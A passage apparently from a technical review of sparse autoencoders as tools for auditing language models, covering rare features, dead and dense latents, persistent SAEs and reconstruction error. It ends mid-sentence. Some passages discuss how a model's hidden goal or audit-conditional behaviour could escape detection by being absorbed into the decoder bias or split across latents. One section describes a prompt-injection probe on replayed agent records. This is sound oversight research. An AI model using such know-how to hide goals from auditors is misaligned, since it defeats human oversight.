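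Noisy benchmarks may hide some of the difference. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, evaluated the same SAE several times with different random seeds. On the standard single-latent probing test, two individual scores had to differ by at least 0.035 before the difference was reliable, which is more than the 0.03 gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder. Two other benchmarks, which measure the effect of deleting selected latents, could give an SAE lower scores the longer it trained.

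An auditor can't conclude from a good score that a dictionary is complete. None of these measures counts how many of the model's features have a corresponding latent, and a dictionary of random directions can score fairly well on several of them. TopK's success on artificial data isn't enough to show completeness either, because frozen versions of TopK were also competitive on Gemma 2 2B.

### Natural gradients and the rare tail

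*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to how slowly SAEs learn rare features. In ordinary gradient descent, a latent active on a fraction ρ of tokens receives an average update proportional to ρ. For an isolated feature, the error in its direction shrinks as e^(−ηρt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. A feature active on 0.05% of samples is therefore learned 800 times more slowly than one active on 40%. Most SAEs are trained with the Adam optimiser, which rescales the updates and removes part of this gap. In a simplified analysis, the slowest direction would still take at least √800 (about 28) times as long to learn as the fastest.

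BeFOND uses natural gradients, which measure a change by its effect on the probabilities the model assigns to the data. Here, this amounts to dividing out how often the latents are active. Under idealised conditions, the error shrinks as e^(−ηt) for every feature, whatever its frequency.

BeFOND also replaces the standard encoder, which decides in one step whether a latent is active, usually from the activation's projection onto one fixed direction. Vafaii and colleagues prove that such a projection cannot give the exact probability that a feature is present when the feature's direction partly overlaps another's. BeFOND instead revises its estimates repeatedly, so once one latent accounts for part of an activation, the evidence for overlapping latents weakens.

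*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests sparse autoencoders on artificial activations with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features can be active only when a more general feature is. Frequencies range from 40% down to 0.05%, while average strengths range only from 5 to 4. If a latent's value is proportional to its feature's frequency times its squared strength, a latent for the most common feature is worth about 1,250 times as much as one for the rarest. The features are also less crowded than in Korznikov's data, so the estimated noise from interference is about 0.21 times a feature's strength instead of 0.45.

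In the main test, every SAE had 16,384 latents, the same as the number of true features. The table shows how well they detected the rarest quarter of the features. The F1 score combines the share of a feature's occurrences that a latent catches with the share of the latent's activations that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Matching Pursuit is an SAE that chooses its latents one at a time, each to reconstruct the part of the input that the earlier ones missed.

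| Method | Original training | Modified training |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.82 | not tested |
| BeFOND | 0.95 | not applicable |

The modified versions used the same SAE types but added steps to bring unused latents back into use, a learning rate that fell near the end of training, and a different target L0. Vafaii and colleagues ran each modified version only once.

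The benchmark suits BeFOND in some ways. BeFOND's latents are designed to be either on or off, and the features in the data have nearly constant strengths. Even the rarest features are common by the standards of a language model. A feature with a frequency of 0.05% appears about 100,000 times in 200 million samples and is 6,000 times as common as the threshold concepts in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE.

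BeFOND also did well on Gemma 2 2B, but those tests did not target rare features. With 524,000 latents, it scored 0.789 on a larger single-latent probing test, against 0.774 for the best standard SAE trained on the same 50 million tokens. On editing, it scored 0.827 against 0.748. Both gains are well above the noise that Chanin measured for these tests. However, the higher editing score is weak evidence that the dictionary is closer to the model's true features, because a soft-frozen decoder matched a trained SAE on that test. A concept that occurs once in ten million tokens would have appeared about five times in the 50 million training tokens. BeFOND also takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

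### How much of the failure comes from training

The modified SAEs give the clearest estimate of how much of the shortfall comes from optimisation, because their objective stayed almost the same. On the rarest quarter of the features, better training closed 44% of the gap to BeFOND for BatchTopK, 71% for JumpReLU and 81% for Matryoshka. This suggests that optimisation accounts for roughly half to four-fifths of the shortfall when a dictionary has room for every feature. The true share could be higher, since BeFOND's remaining lead may also come partly from its learning rule, or lower, since the new L0 targets changed the objective slightly.

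BeFOND's advantage was much smaller when the dictionary had too few latents to cover every feature. With a full-sized dictionary, the average similarity between latents and the true features they matched was 0.90 for BeFOND and 0.58 for Matryoshka. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, the scores were 0.81 and 0.76. At least three-quarters of the features can't have their own latent in a dictionary that small, however good the training is. Natural gradients let the dictionary learn rare features as quickly as common ones, but they don't make a latent for a rare feature more valuable.

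Results from a full-sized dictionary can be misleading. With one, Matching Pursuit came second to BeFOND among the original methods at detecting rare features, but with 4,096 latents it matched the true features less well than BatchTopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that in a small dictionary, Matching Pursuit improves its reconstruction by fitting the noise from overlapping features instead of learning the features themselves. They recommend testing with the smaller dictionary because SAEs for language models probably always have fewer latents than the model has features.

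If an SAE trained on a real model misses a variable that is well above the frequency threshold, a training failure is plausible, and another run or a better training method may find the variable. The objective is the main obstacle for variables far below the threshold. The threshold rule implies that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would have been about 30 times too rare for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, even if better training had kept all 34 million of its latents alive. Finding that concept would take a much larger dictionary or training text in which it appears more often, unless the model represented it unusually strongly.

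## Dictionary entries that never activate

Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE were alive, which left less room for rare concepts. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died in other SAEs when they took no countermeasures. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares many models using the same SAE settings. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. On ESM3, another protein model, the dead share ranged from under 20% to over 80% depending on the layer.

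### How a latent dies

A latent's pre-activation is e·(x − b) + c, where e is its row of encoder weights and c is its own offset. The latent's activation z is 0 on any token where the pre-activation is negative or, under TopK, not among the k largest.

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a slight change in that weight. The reconstruction includes the latent's decoder direction multiplied by z, so changing the direction has no effect when z is 0. A slight change to e moves the pre-activation a little but leaves z at 0. Both gradients are therefore zero. If z is 0 on every token, the latent stays unchanged while the rest of the dictionary trains.

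A dead latent can become active again only if something else changes. The bias b enters every latent's pre-activation, so a shift in b can raise a dead latent's pre-activation above zero. In a TopK SAE, the active latents can also weaken until a dead one ranks among the k largest.

Some latents start out dead and others die later. When Simon and colleagues used a very strong L1 penalty on an SAE that started with no dead latents, about 80% of its latents died. A high learning rate can also kill latents. The Adam optimiser is another risk because it keeps a running average of past gradients. When a latent has been inactive for a long time, that average is out of date, and a single activation can trigger an oversized update that makes the latent inactive again.

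### Attempts to revive dead latents

Resampling, an early remedy, pauses training to find the dead latents and resets each one to point toward an input that the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues resampled four times while training ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 and ended up with few dead latents.

Gao's group trained their TopK autoencoders with an auxiliary loss, AuxK, that applies throughout training. A latent counts as dead once it has been inactive for, typically, 10 million tokens. On each token, the 512 dead latents with the largest values are used to reconstruct the error left by the main dictionary. The squared error of this reconstruction, multiplied by 1/32, is added to the loss, which gives those latents a gradient. The group also initialized each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent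 GPT-4 dictionary were dead.

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) measured the effect of AuxK on its own in SAEs with 9,216 latents, trained on Gemini text embeddings for medical search. With 64 latents active per text, AuxK cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38. Allowing 256 active latents without AuxK also reduced the number, to 374.

A training method that leaves few dead latents on one model may leave many on another. In April 2024, Anthropic reported less than 1% dead latents without any revival method, and said its recipe worked for dictionaries of up to several million latents. A month later, Templeton and colleagues reported 35% dead latents in a 4-million-latent dictionary they had trained in much the same way on Claude 3 Sonnet. By January 2025, Anthropic had added a small penalty on inactive latents, which gives them a gradient, and had begun setting each latent's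 starting offset so that it fires at a chosen rate. The team called the penalty extremely helpful but gave no figures.

### Why latents can start out dead

Simon's group found that many latents are dead before training begins because of the average activation vector. Suppose one dimension of x is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on the large dimension gets a constant contribution of about +10 and fires on every input, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10 and never fires.

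More generally, let μ be the average activation vector. With b and c at zero, the pre-activation splits into two parts:

e·x = e·μ + e·(x − μ)

The left-hand part of the sum is the same for every token, and only the other part depends on the text. The researchers measured the imbalance as γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. If the varying part follows a bell curve, the expected share of latents with negative pre-activations on all N test examples is

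Φ(−C/γ)

Here Φ(v) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below v, and C is about 4.26 for N = 100,000. The formula gives 1.7% when γ is 2 and 39% when γ is 15. The result can't exceed 50%, because about half of all random directions point toward the mean.

TopK leaves more latents dead because a latent must also rank among the k highest to activate. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, the expected dead share at high γ is about Φ(2.42 − C/γ), or 98% when γ is 15. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and about 98% of the latents in their autoencoders were dead at the start of training. Across 454 layers from language, vision, protein and genomic models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the dead share under TopK.

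Training can undo this damage as b learns the mean, but slowly. On synthetic data with γ at 20, latents that were dead only because TopK never selected them revived within about 200,000 steps. Those whose pre-activations were always negative revived much more slowly, and not at all with b frozen. With γ at 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

AuxK doesn't solve this problem because it also applies a ReLU, so a latent with a negative pre-activation still gets no gradient. Simon's group found that AuxK mainly keeps other latents' pre-activations from dropping below zero during training. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports the same problem and lets 1% of each negative value through in the auxiliary loss, which gives those latents a gradient that can help them recover.

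### Starting from the mean

To prevent dead latents, Simon and colleagues tested setting b to the centre of the activations before training, which removes the constant part. On AlphaFold3, this reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. On a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centring.

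They also counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching latent, meaning one that detected the concept with an F1 score above 0.7:

| Latents in the dictionary | Ordinary training | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centred dictionary covered more concepts than an ordinary one four times its size.

The choice of centre affects how many latents are dead at the start. On one layer of ModernBERT-Large, a language model, a few extreme tokens distorted the ordinary mean, and centring on it raised the dead share from 35% to 88%. Centring on the geometric median, which such tokens barely affect, reduced it to zero. Centring wasn't enough for Evo1, a genomic model in which 4 of 4,096 directions carry 99% of the variation. There, 73% of latents were still dead at the start because latents aligned with the few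 strong directions were always selected ahead of them. Rescaling all directions to equal variance prevented these deaths, but it also changes what the SAE tries to reconstruct.

The evidence for this explanation is strongest outside language. Simon's group could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. The explanation also can't fully account for the dead latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs. All three SAEs used ReLU and were trained on the same layer, and Φ(−C/γ) doesn't depend on dictionary size, yet the share of dead latents rose steeply as the dictionary grew. Latents in the larger SAEs may have recovered more slowly, or more of them may have died during training.

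### Latents that almost never activate

A latent can also be nearly dead. In 2023, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated Anthropic's first work on sparse autoencoders and found that more than half of the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these latents had nearly the same encoder direction, so they were responding to much the same thing rather than to many different rare concepts. Nobody could identify what they were responding to, and their decoder directions looked random.

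In February 2024, Anthropic proposed an explanation for why some latents never activate. Some neurons in the language model are weakly active on all text, so they give the encoder a nearly constant input. A latent can have a negative weight on that input, which makes it less likely to activate. The researchers think these latents never learned a useful direction, and that the sparsity penalty was pushing them towards not activating at all.

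The shared encoder direction also appeared when Nanda trained another SAE from a different random start. It probably reappeared because of the weakly active neurons, although reappearance across runs is usually a good sign. Comparing decoder directions would have exposed the problem.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw something similar in synthetic data. Some latents that their test counted as dead still fired occasionally, which the researchers took as a sign of poor training. Even the rarest feature in that data would have been active about 500 times in the million samples they used for the count, so a latent that fired far less often was not a reliable detector of any feature. An auditor should check what a rare latent responds to before concluding that the dictionary has learned a rare concept.

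### What the dead count implies about rare features

A large number of dead latents doesn't show that the model has rare features the SAE failed to learn, because latents can be dead before training starts. The differences in dead latents between GPT-2 and the protein models mostly reflect the geometry of the models' activations.

Dead latents matter because they waste capacity, but a low count does not show good coverage. Only 2% of the latents in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE were dead, yet it missed more rare concepts than the two larger ones.

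It is less clear whether revived latents would represent rare concepts. Resampling and AuxK both direct them towards the errors that remain on ordinary text, and splitting a common concept more finely may reduce those errors more than adding a latent for a rare one. The original resampling procedure also drew its new directions from about 819,000 inputs at a time. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would have about an 8% chance of appearing in such a sample.

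The ESM3 results are consistent with the feature splitting that *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes in larger dictionaries. With centring, going from 2,048 to 8,192 latents added only 27 of the listed concepts, though nearly all of the 6,144 new latents were presumably alive. The other new latents may split known concepts or represent concepts that weren't on the list.

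Centring raised the number of concepts found by the 8,192-latent dictionary from 73 to 127. But the researchers had chosen the 187 test concepts from a list of 833 because an earlier protein model had shown at least moderate results on them, which may have excluded many of the rarest. Their synthetic test can't show whether centring helps find rare features either, because every feature in it was equally common. A better test would repeat the Claude 3 Sonnet element count on two SAEs of the same size, one with many dead latents and one with few, and compare their thresholds.

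### Dead on one sample, active on another

The number of latents counted as dead also depends on how much text the researchers check. If a latent activates independently on each token with probability p, its chance of never activating over 10 million tokens is about e^(−10,000,000p). That chance is 43% for a latent whose concept appears about once in 12 million tokens, the threshold for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, and 90% for a latent active on one token in 100 million. Real mentions of a concept cluster in a few documents, which makes it even more likely that a sample contains none.

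Simon's group checked 100,000 examples and found that the share of dead latents had levelled off by then. This suggests most of those latents never activate on that kind of data, but it doesn't show whether they would activate on other kinds.

Whether a latent activates can depend more on the type of text than on the amount. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) used crosscoders to compare a chat model with its base model. Many of the latents specific to the chat model activated mainly on the special tokens that mark the structure of a conversation. Web pages lack those tokens, so such latents could look dead in a sample of web pages of any size. A latent for a model's reaction to being threatened with shutdown, if one existed, could also fail to activate on web text for the same reason.

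But a latent must have been active during training to learn such a role. If researchers train an SAE on billions of tokens and test it on 10 million, a latent could learn from a few hundred training examples and still not activate in the test. A latent that was never active in training has learned nothing from the data. It might still activate on unusual text because the average activation is different there, but its direction would then mean little.

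Researchers can sometimes study a silent unit without finding text that activates it. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) used the weights of GPT-2 Small and a single sample text to identify hundreds of neurons that respond to properties of the surrounding text, including some that were silent on the sample. The neurons were in the first layer of a small model, and the method may not extend to SAE latents deep in a large one.

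An auditor can more easily run the whole dictionary, including latents marked as dead, on conversations that resemble the situation they are concerned about. Researchers often drop dead latents before analysis, as the crosscoder study did, so a search of the labelled latents could miss one that activates only in those conversations. If a dead latent does activate, the auditor still has to test it on fresh examples with and without the suspected concept, because the latent may never have learned anything.

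## Variables that are active on most tokens

A variable that is active on nearly every token can also end up without a latent. The training data contains many examples of it, but it may vary so little that a latent for it would add almost nothing to the reconstruction.

### How the decoder bias absorbs a constant

Suppose that a variable is on for a fraction p of tokens and that it moves the activation vector by m along a fixed direction whenever it is on. The decoder bias can supply its average contribution, pm, without any penalty. The squared error that remains is the variable's variance:

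p(1 − p)m²

A latent for a variable can reduce reconstruction error by at most the variable's variance. If the variable is active at the same strength on every token, its variance is zero, so the latent doesn't reduce the error at all, however strong the variable is. If a model pursued a goal with equal strength on every token, the goal would go entirely into the bias and leave no latent to inspect. Reading the bias wouldn't help much either, because it is a single vector that adds up everything constant in the activations.

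A variable with magnitude m that is on 95% of the time has a variance of 0.0475m², the same as one that is on 5% of the time. The SAE can represent it with a latent that is active on 95% of tokens. Or it can add the variable to the bias and use a latent that points the opposite way, which subtracts the variable on the 5% of tokens where it is off. Both give a perfect reconstruction, but the sparsity penalty is 19 times smaller for the subtracting latent.

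That latent is active on the few tokens where the variable is not. In a corpus that is 95% English, for example, a variable for English text would probably show up as a latent for other languages. If a model pursued a hidden goal except when someone mentioned an audit, the matching latent might have a label like "mentions of audits", and an auditor would have little reason to connect it with a goal.

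Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a version of this for a single variable under an L1 penalty, in an idealised setting without a real encoder's limits. When λ is small, the best bias is the variable's median, because the L1 cost is then proportional to the average distance between the variable and the bias, which the median minimises. If a variable is on at a fixed strength 95% of the time, its median is that strength.

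If the strength varies from token to token, some values usually fall above the median and others below it. Latent activations can't be negative, so the SAE needs two opposite latents, as it does for any signed variable. Each is active on at most half of the tokens.

Under TopK, such a pair of latents takes up one of the k places on nearly every token, as a single dense latent would. When k is 20, that is 5% of the places, and training keeps the pair only if the pair reduces reconstruction error more than the latents that would otherwise take that place.

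### Pairs of opposite latents

Sun and colleagues found these pairs in real SAEs by giving each latent an antipodality score. They compared the latent with every other latent in the dictionary, multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions, and kept the highest product. Two latents with exactly opposite encoder directions and exactly opposite decoder directions score −1 × −1 = 1. Two near-duplicates would also score close to 1, but the researchers didn't find any.

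Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. An earlier workshop version, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the two members of a pair are never active on the same token. Some dense latents align closely with the decoder bias, which is expected if the bias holds a variable's typical value and the pair adjusts it up or down.

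An auditor should therefore treat a pair of latents as one signed number. Automatic labelling describes each latent separately, so it can give the two halves of one variable labels that seem unrelated.

Some newer SAEs let a latent be positive or negative. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values and outperformed TopK and JumpReLU on probing and steering tasks across four language models. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK reconstructed activations worse than TopK on Pythia-160M and on an image model, perhaps because of differences in training. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the fixed k with learned thresholds on both sides of zero. These designs use one latent instead of two for an always-on variable that takes both signs, which makes the variable easier to read, but that latent would still be active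 on most tokens.

### Whether dense latents come from the model

Dense latents could be a by-product of SAE training. To test this, Sun's group trained a TopK SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B (layer 25) and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They removed that subspace from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents.

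With both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control still learned many. If SAE training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared in the remaining space. The number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 steps, so longer training didn't remove them.

The control has a weakness, because ordinary latents probably account for much less of the variation in the activations than dense latents do. The experiment alone can't rule out that SAEs place dense latents wherever the variance is high, whether or not the model uses those directions for anything in particular. However, high variance is not the whole explanation, because when the researchers compared dense latents with the five directions of greatest variance, only one pair closely matched the top direction and the others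 had little overlap with any of the five.

It is less clear that each dense latent matches one of the model's own variables. In the workshop version, SAEs trained from different random starts agreed on the dense subspace but not on the individual latents within it. This makes sense because dense variables are nearly always on together, so many different sets of directions reconstruct them about equally well. An SAE can find a rare variable's direction more easily, from the tokens on which few other variables are on. A dense latent may therefore be a mixture of two variables, and Sun's group suspect that some are just noisy combinations of sparse ones.

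An auditor studying a dense variable would do better to fit a probe to the whole dense subspace than to interpret its latents one by one.

### What the dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents in Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B into six classes. They consider the cutoffs reasonable for illustration, and a few latents fit more than one class.

| Class | Test | Where it appears |
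|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Sentences and paragraphs before layer 10, whole text throughout |
| Context binding | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the intended direction | Middle layers |
| Entropy regulation | More than 0.2 of the encoder weight lies in the ten directions with the least direct effect on the next token | Last layers |
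| Alphabet | At least 90% of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character | Last layer |
| Meaningful words | An AUC above 0.75 when predicting its activity from whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | One pair in most layers |

AUC measures how well one variable predicts another, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

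The position latents seem to track the structure of a text and not just its punctuation. The latents for position within a paragraph did not respond to line breaks that the researchers had added only for formatting. The alphabet latents concern the next token. One was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. Twenty-one alphabet latents were dense at layer 25, making up 20% of the dense latents there.

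The entropy latents affect how confident the model is. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens. Before predicting, the model divides its activation vector by the vector's size. If an earlier layer writes a large value in a direction that hardly affects the prediction, the division shrinks everything else and the prediction becomes less certain. Sun's group removed one pair of these latents and entropy fell. When they held the divisor fixed, removing the pair lowered entropy much less, which supports this explanation.

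A latent can pass one of these tests and still be unexplained. At layer 25, about 40% of the dense latents passed the entropy test, but removing some of them barely changed the entropy. The principal-component pair passes a purely geometric test, and its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers say they explained less than half of the dense latents. They studied one small model in detail, with one dictionary size per layer.

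### Latents whose meaning changes with the text

Context-binding latents stay active over long stretches of text. They are the most difficult class for an auditor because the specific subject they seem to track within a document changes from one document to the next. For example, a pair from layer 12 separated facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

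To test whether these latents affect what the model writes, Sun's group gave Gemma 2 2B passages of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent in a pair was active. The model then continued each passage three times, once without steering and once steered towards each latent. To steer, the researchers removed the pair's directions from the activation and added the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that passage. A second language model judged which latent's phrases each continuation resembled, or whether this was unclear.

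When steering changed the judgement, the change was usually in the intended direction. The rate was 76.5% for one pair in layer 12 and 81.5% for one in layer 13, while random changes would give roughly 50%. Across the 11 best pairs, the judge called only 2% to 5% of cases unclear. When it compared the continuations with phrases from other documents instead, it called 53% to 80% unclear.

The labels changed in the same way. Given five examples from a single document, a language model labelled one of these latents "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music". With examples from another document, the label was about trauma and children's mental health. When the examples came from several documents, the labels became vague. One described a reference to a specific concept by its name.

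Sun and colleagues suggest that the latents work like registers, which hold whichever subject is current. A register's meaning changes between documents, so a label based on one document is wrong for the next, and a label based on many gives almost no information. If such a latent marked the deceptive passages in one conversation, searching the labels for "deception" would miss it. An auditor would have to examine the latent's activity within that conversation.

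The researchers can't rule out the simpler explanation that each latent tracks one abstract property that nobody has managed to name. Running the same test on ordinary sparse latents would help, because their continuations should still match phrases from other documents.

### Dense latents in a larger dictionary

In April 2025, Anthropic inspected the ten densest latents in a 30-million-latent cross-layer transcoder from its study of one of its Haiku models. The researchers found plausible interpretations for six of them. Many concerned basic features of text, such as commas, newlines, content words, and places where a sentence could or couldn't end.

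The team had often assumed that dense latents were noise, and they were surprised that these had survived in such a large dictionary, where they expected feature splitting to break them into sparser latents. They found no opposite pairs. Even the latents for likely and unlikely sentence endings had a similarity of only −0.14. This doesn't contradict Sun's results, because a transcoder's latents describe steps in a computation, and two steps with complementary triggers needn't have opposite effects.

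Neither team identified a dense latent for a safety-relevant variable, such as deception, a hidden goal or awareness of being tested. The results show that high density alone is no reason for suspicion, because the dense latents explained so far mostly relate to routine matters such as grammar and position.

These studies are weak evidence that dangerous dense variables don't exist. Sun's group mainly used ordinary text and a small model that nobody had trained to have a hidden goal, and most of the dense latents remain unexplained. Anthropic examined only ten dense latents and could not interpret four of them. A goal that was always active at a constant strength also wouldn't appear as a dense latent, because the autoencoder's bias would absorb it.

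### The case for removing dense latents

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method meant to train SAEs without dense latents. They wanted dictionaries that people could read, and latents active on more than about 10% of tokens often seemed uninterpretable.

These latents are few, but they matter because they are active so often. Judging by the alphabet figures, layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B has about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of the dictionary. Each is active on at least 10% of tokens, so an average token activates at least ten of them. They would barely affect an average interpretability score that counts every latent equally, so Smith's group prefer to weight each latent's score by how often it is active.

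They traced the problem to JumpReLU's standard sparsity penalty, which depends only on the sum of the latents' activation frequencies. One latent that is active on half of all tokens costs as much as 500 latents that are each active on one token in a thousand. Their modified penalty adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency, so a latent with frequency f costs an amount proportional to

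f + f²/f₀

where f₀ sets the frequency at which the extra cost becomes important. If f₀ is 0.1, a latent active on 0.1% of tokens pays 1% more than before, while one active on 50% pays six times as much.

In SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the penalty largely eliminated dense latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU at the same L0, but compared well with TopK. Frequency-weighted interpretability scores tended to be better than for standard JumpReLU, while unweighted scores showed no clear pattern.

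For someone who wants a readable summary of a model's activations, that is a reasonable trade. But we can't tell from the scores whether the SAE now represents the dense variables more clearly or has only broken them up. In a discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the notes that describes the penalty, a reader objected that dense latents might span a real dense subspace. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could make the dictionary a less accurate description of the model while improving its interpretability scores. The researchers had raised this possibility themselves and agreed that it was plausible. They had not tested the method on probing or steering.

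Google DeepMind later used a stronger version of the penalty in a large public collection of SAEs for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report that they could eliminate all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. Google DeepMind trained every dictionary in the collection with a frequency penalty, according to its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

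If an auditor finds no dense latents in this collection, the training method is the cause, so the result is not evidence about Gemma 3. Any dense variables in the model must be in the bias, in the reconstruction error or spread across many rarer latents. Feature absorption makes this spreading more likely. The release notes for another set of SAEs, *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, describe how absorption breaks up standard SAEs' latents for frequent concepts such as parts of speech, and recommend Matryoshka training as a better way to find those concepts. Gemma Scope 2 also uses a form of Matryoshka training, which may partly offset the effect of absorption.

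Position in the text would make a good test of what the penalty does. Researchers could train two SAEs on the same activations, one with the penalty and one without, and compare how many latents a probe needs to recover position from each. If the probe needed many more latents from the penalised SAE, the penalty would have split up a variable that the model represents in one place.

### Variables that persist through a conversation

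Some variables are dense only in certain texts. The topic of a document, or a model's representation that it is being tested, might be present for hundreds of tokens in one text and absent from the next. A standard SAE encodes each token separately, so it needs an active latent for such a variable at every token where the variable is present.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reserves part of the dictionary for slow variables and trains those latents to activate similarly on neighbouring tokens. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) instead learn how long each latent's activity should last. They first showed that standard SAEs miss some persistent information. After a latent was active, later activation vectors still had a larger component than usual along its direction, and this effect faded faster when they joined sentences from unrelated documents.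 Including the latents' past activity also reduced reconstruction error on later tokens.

In a persistent SAE, each latent has a state h that carries over from one token to the next:

h_t = r·h_(t−1) + (1 − r)·a_t

Here a_t is the latent's new activation on token t, and r is a learned number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the state fades. The decoder reconstructs the activation vector from the states. If r is 0.99, a single activation of 100 raises the state by 1, and half of that increase remains 69 tokens later. The sparsity limit applies only to new activations, so a slow variable can count toward it once, when the variable begins, instead of on every token.

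Luo and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and reconstruction was about as good as with BatchTopK. Most latents were fast, but the slowest 1% carried much of the information about a text's subject. A probe using latents chosen only for their slowness identified the subject nearly as well as one using latents chosen with subject labels. The slow latents were harder to label, though. On Gemma 2 2B, their automatic labels scored 0.79, compared with 0.89 for the fast ones.

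The researchers also ran a test closer to an audit, in which they replayed records of an AI agent through Gemma 2 2B. The agent's task included an untrusted text that sometimes contained a malicious instruction. They kept only failed attacks, so that the agent's behaviour wouldn't reveal whether an attack had occurred. They trained a probe at the end of the untrusted text and tested whether it could detect the instruction up to 350 tokens later. Fast latents and standard SAEs gave the strongest signal at the start, but their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slow latents kept a clearer signal. Steering along the slow latents' directions also had the largest and most consistent effect when the researchers asked Gemma whether an attack had occurred.

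This suggests that some persistent variables are easier to read when the SAE has a memory. Averaging latents over a whole conversational turn is simpler and gives part of the same benefit. However, the variable in this test was a fact about the text, not an intention of the model, and training the probe required labelled examples. Gemma was also processing another model's work, so the result doesn't show what the agent itself represented.

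A memory doesn't help with a variable that is constant across all conversations. The variable still has zero variance, so the bias can absorb it. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* even discourages the reserved latents from behaving alike in different texts, to stop them from becoming constant. Such a variable will have variance only if the training data includes cases where it is absent. For example, researchers could train one SAE on equal amounts of data from two versions of a model, only one of which has the suspected goal. The goal would then be active on half of the tokens, and a latent for it could reduce the reconstruction error by up to 0.25m², the most that the variance formula allows. If the goal arose late enough in training, an auditor could use an earlier checkpoint as the version without it.

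## What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE splits each activation vector into a reconstruction and an error, x = x̂ + e. An auditor who has the activations can inspect both, so a variable without a latent may still be visible in the error.

The reconstruction error usually contains only part of a missing latent's contribution. In the example with three latents, deleting the latent (0.6, 0.8) changed the reconstruction of (4, 5) to (1, 5), leaving an error of (3, 0). Projecting that error onto the missing latent's direction gives 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, although the latent's strength was 5. The other 3.2 is in the reconstruction, attributed to a latent with a different direction.

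### How large the error is

Researchers usually report how much of the variance in the activations an SAE explains. According to Shi and colleagues, each of the three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%, which could leave up to 35% unexplained.

A much higher score can also hide a large error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines SAEs for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance. Nearly all of that variance lies along a single direction, which the SAEs rebuild almost exactly. In the remaining directions, which the paper calls content, they leave 33.0% of the variance unexplained. The usual score therefore understates the content error by a factor of about 890. Across the models in the study, standard SAEs with 64 active latents leave between 12% and 33% of the content variance unexplained.

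### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what this error consists of. They ran 300 passages through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected the errors of public SAEs on about 247,000 tokens. They then fitted two linear regressions on 150,000 of the tokens and tested them on the rest:

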